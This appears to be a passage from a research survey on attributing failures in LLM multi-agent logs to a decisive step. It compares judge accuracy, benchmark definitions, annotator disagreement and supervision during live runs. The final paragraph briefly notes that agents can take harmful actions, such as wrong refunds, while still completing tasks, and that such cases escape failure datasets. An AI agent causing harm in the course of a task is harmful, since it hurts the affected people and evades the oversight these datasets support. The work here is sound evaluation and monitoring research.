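Judges often pick a step after the original error. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues explain that later steps carry the mistake forward and may look worse. In one log, a wrong click at step 12 opens an irrelevant page, and the agent spends the following steps on conspicuous, failed attempts to recover.

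*DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents at tracing data faults to their source, measured this tendency. When the older model GPT-4o mini was wrong, 60% of its answers lay on the path between the cause and the symptom, and on average it stopped about one link short of the cause. GPT-5 mini named no cause in 60% of cases, but when it named one, it was right 88% of the time.

In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, GPT-4o as a judge tended to pick an early cause when the labeled step was the one where the agent gave up. Explaining this labeling convention to another model raised its accuracy on one set of logs from 41% to 85%, so many of its apparent errors came from using a different definition of "decisive".

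Accuracy also falls in longer logs. In the 2025 tests on Who&When, all three procedures scored close to 0% on logs of 93 to 130 steps. DeFA found the exact step in 45.8% of logs with 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, collected logs of 1,140 natural failures, with an average of 156 steps. The step people marked as decisive came a median of 48 steps before the end. Their own method found it in 24.1% of logs, and the best of five earlier methods found it in 13.2%. One of those five searches through the dependencies between steps. Rafi (2026), in *FALAT*, reported that this search improved accuracy on Who&When. With the same underlying model on both sets of logs, it found at least 30% of the marked steps in Who&When but only 2.8% in the longer logs of *LongRCA Bench*.

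The tasks also differ, so length may not explain the whole drop. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared logs from the same source, accuracy did not consistently fall as the marked step got further from the end. On two of the five sources, all the methods did worse on the logs with the most text than on those with the least. The amount of text to search may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

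Finding the first error in a mathematical solution is a simpler version of the task. ProcessBench gives a model a written solution and asks it to identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Naagarajan and Streif compared judging methods with rules that used only a step's position. The judging method was reliably better in six of 30 comparisons, all on ProcessBench. None of the methods they ran on agent logs reliably beat the position rules, although several published systems did. One likely reason is that a reader can check each line of a solution against the lines before it, without knowing how a website or another agent would have responded to a different action. The first wrong line is also easier to define than a decisive error, because it is wrong whether or not correcting it would have saved the answer.

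### How reliable the labels are

Human annotators often disagree about the decisive step. At least two people independently marked each of 294 logs in *LongRCA Bench*. Pairs chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% chose steps more than 20 apart. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of the 1,200 logs they reviewed. A judge that matches the final labels 24.1% of the time is therefore closer to human performance than it may seem. The annotators also used summaries by a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash to navigate the logs, and the same model powered the judges in the main test. The summaries contained no verdicts, but they may have drawn people and judges to the same steps.

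*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently review every step of 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, 16.2% were blamed by all three and 56.1% by only one. For example, one expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks writing code was a reasonable start. The paper argues that labelling a single step as decisive is often wrong in principle, and that judges score poorly on Who&When for this reason, not because they lack ability. When the judges' rankings of the steps were instead compared with the experts' rankings, the judges did much better than chance.

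The objection to single labels is sound, but the conclusion about ability is too strong. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so they may have agreed on the worst step but disagreed about how bad a step must be to count. A ranking score also gives partial credit, so a high score doesn't show that a judge can find the decisive step.

For other datasets, annotators settle their disagreements through discussion. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced *TraceElephant*, for which three annotators talked until they all agreed. Discussion makes the labels more consistent, but the final agreement doesn't show how clear the evidence was.

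Datasets also define the decisive step differently. Suppose an agent skips the inspection at step 0, which will cause an explosion unless it makes an emergency repair at step 50, and it fails to make the repair. Who&When labels step 0, because correcting that choice would have prevented the explosion. *TraceElephant* labels step 50, because that is when the failure became inevitable. A judge that has learned one definition would mislabel this case under the other.

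Another problem with Who&When's definition is that it assumes the later actions also become correct after the correction. Under a literal reading, a typo at turn 1 that the agent fixed at turn 3 would count as the decisive error, because correcting the typo and then doing everything else right would also lead to success. *LongRCA Bench* avoids this by excluding errors that the agent repaired. *ReCast* (2026) instead has the system continue from the corrected step, so the system may repeat its later mistakes.

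A corrected run can fail even if the correction was right. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that a full rerun may also diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. In *ReplayRCA*, no model could repair five of the 62 failures with a single action, apparently because some failures combine several independent mistakes. In other cases, correcting any one of several steps may be enough. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the usual convention of choosing the earliest of these steps, so an early label may partly reflect that convention.

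Finally, annotators already know that a run failed when they judge it. If a plant exploded after skipping an inspection, they would probably blame the skipped inspection, even if the explosion would have happened anyway. A collection of failures would also leave out the plants that skipped the inspection and didn't explode, so the labels alone could not show how much skipping it raised the risk.

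A step that looks wrong afterwards may have been hard to recognize at the time. Canale and Soulis had four models diagnose 62 failed runs afterwards and also supervise the same runs as they unfolded, without knowing how they would end. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 14.5 points lower when supervising than when diagnosing, while the other three models showed no reliable difference.

Like most of the training experiments, these datasets record failed tasks, not harms. Some failures involve harmful actions, such as wrong refunds, but annotators would never see the log of an agent that caused harm and still completed its task.
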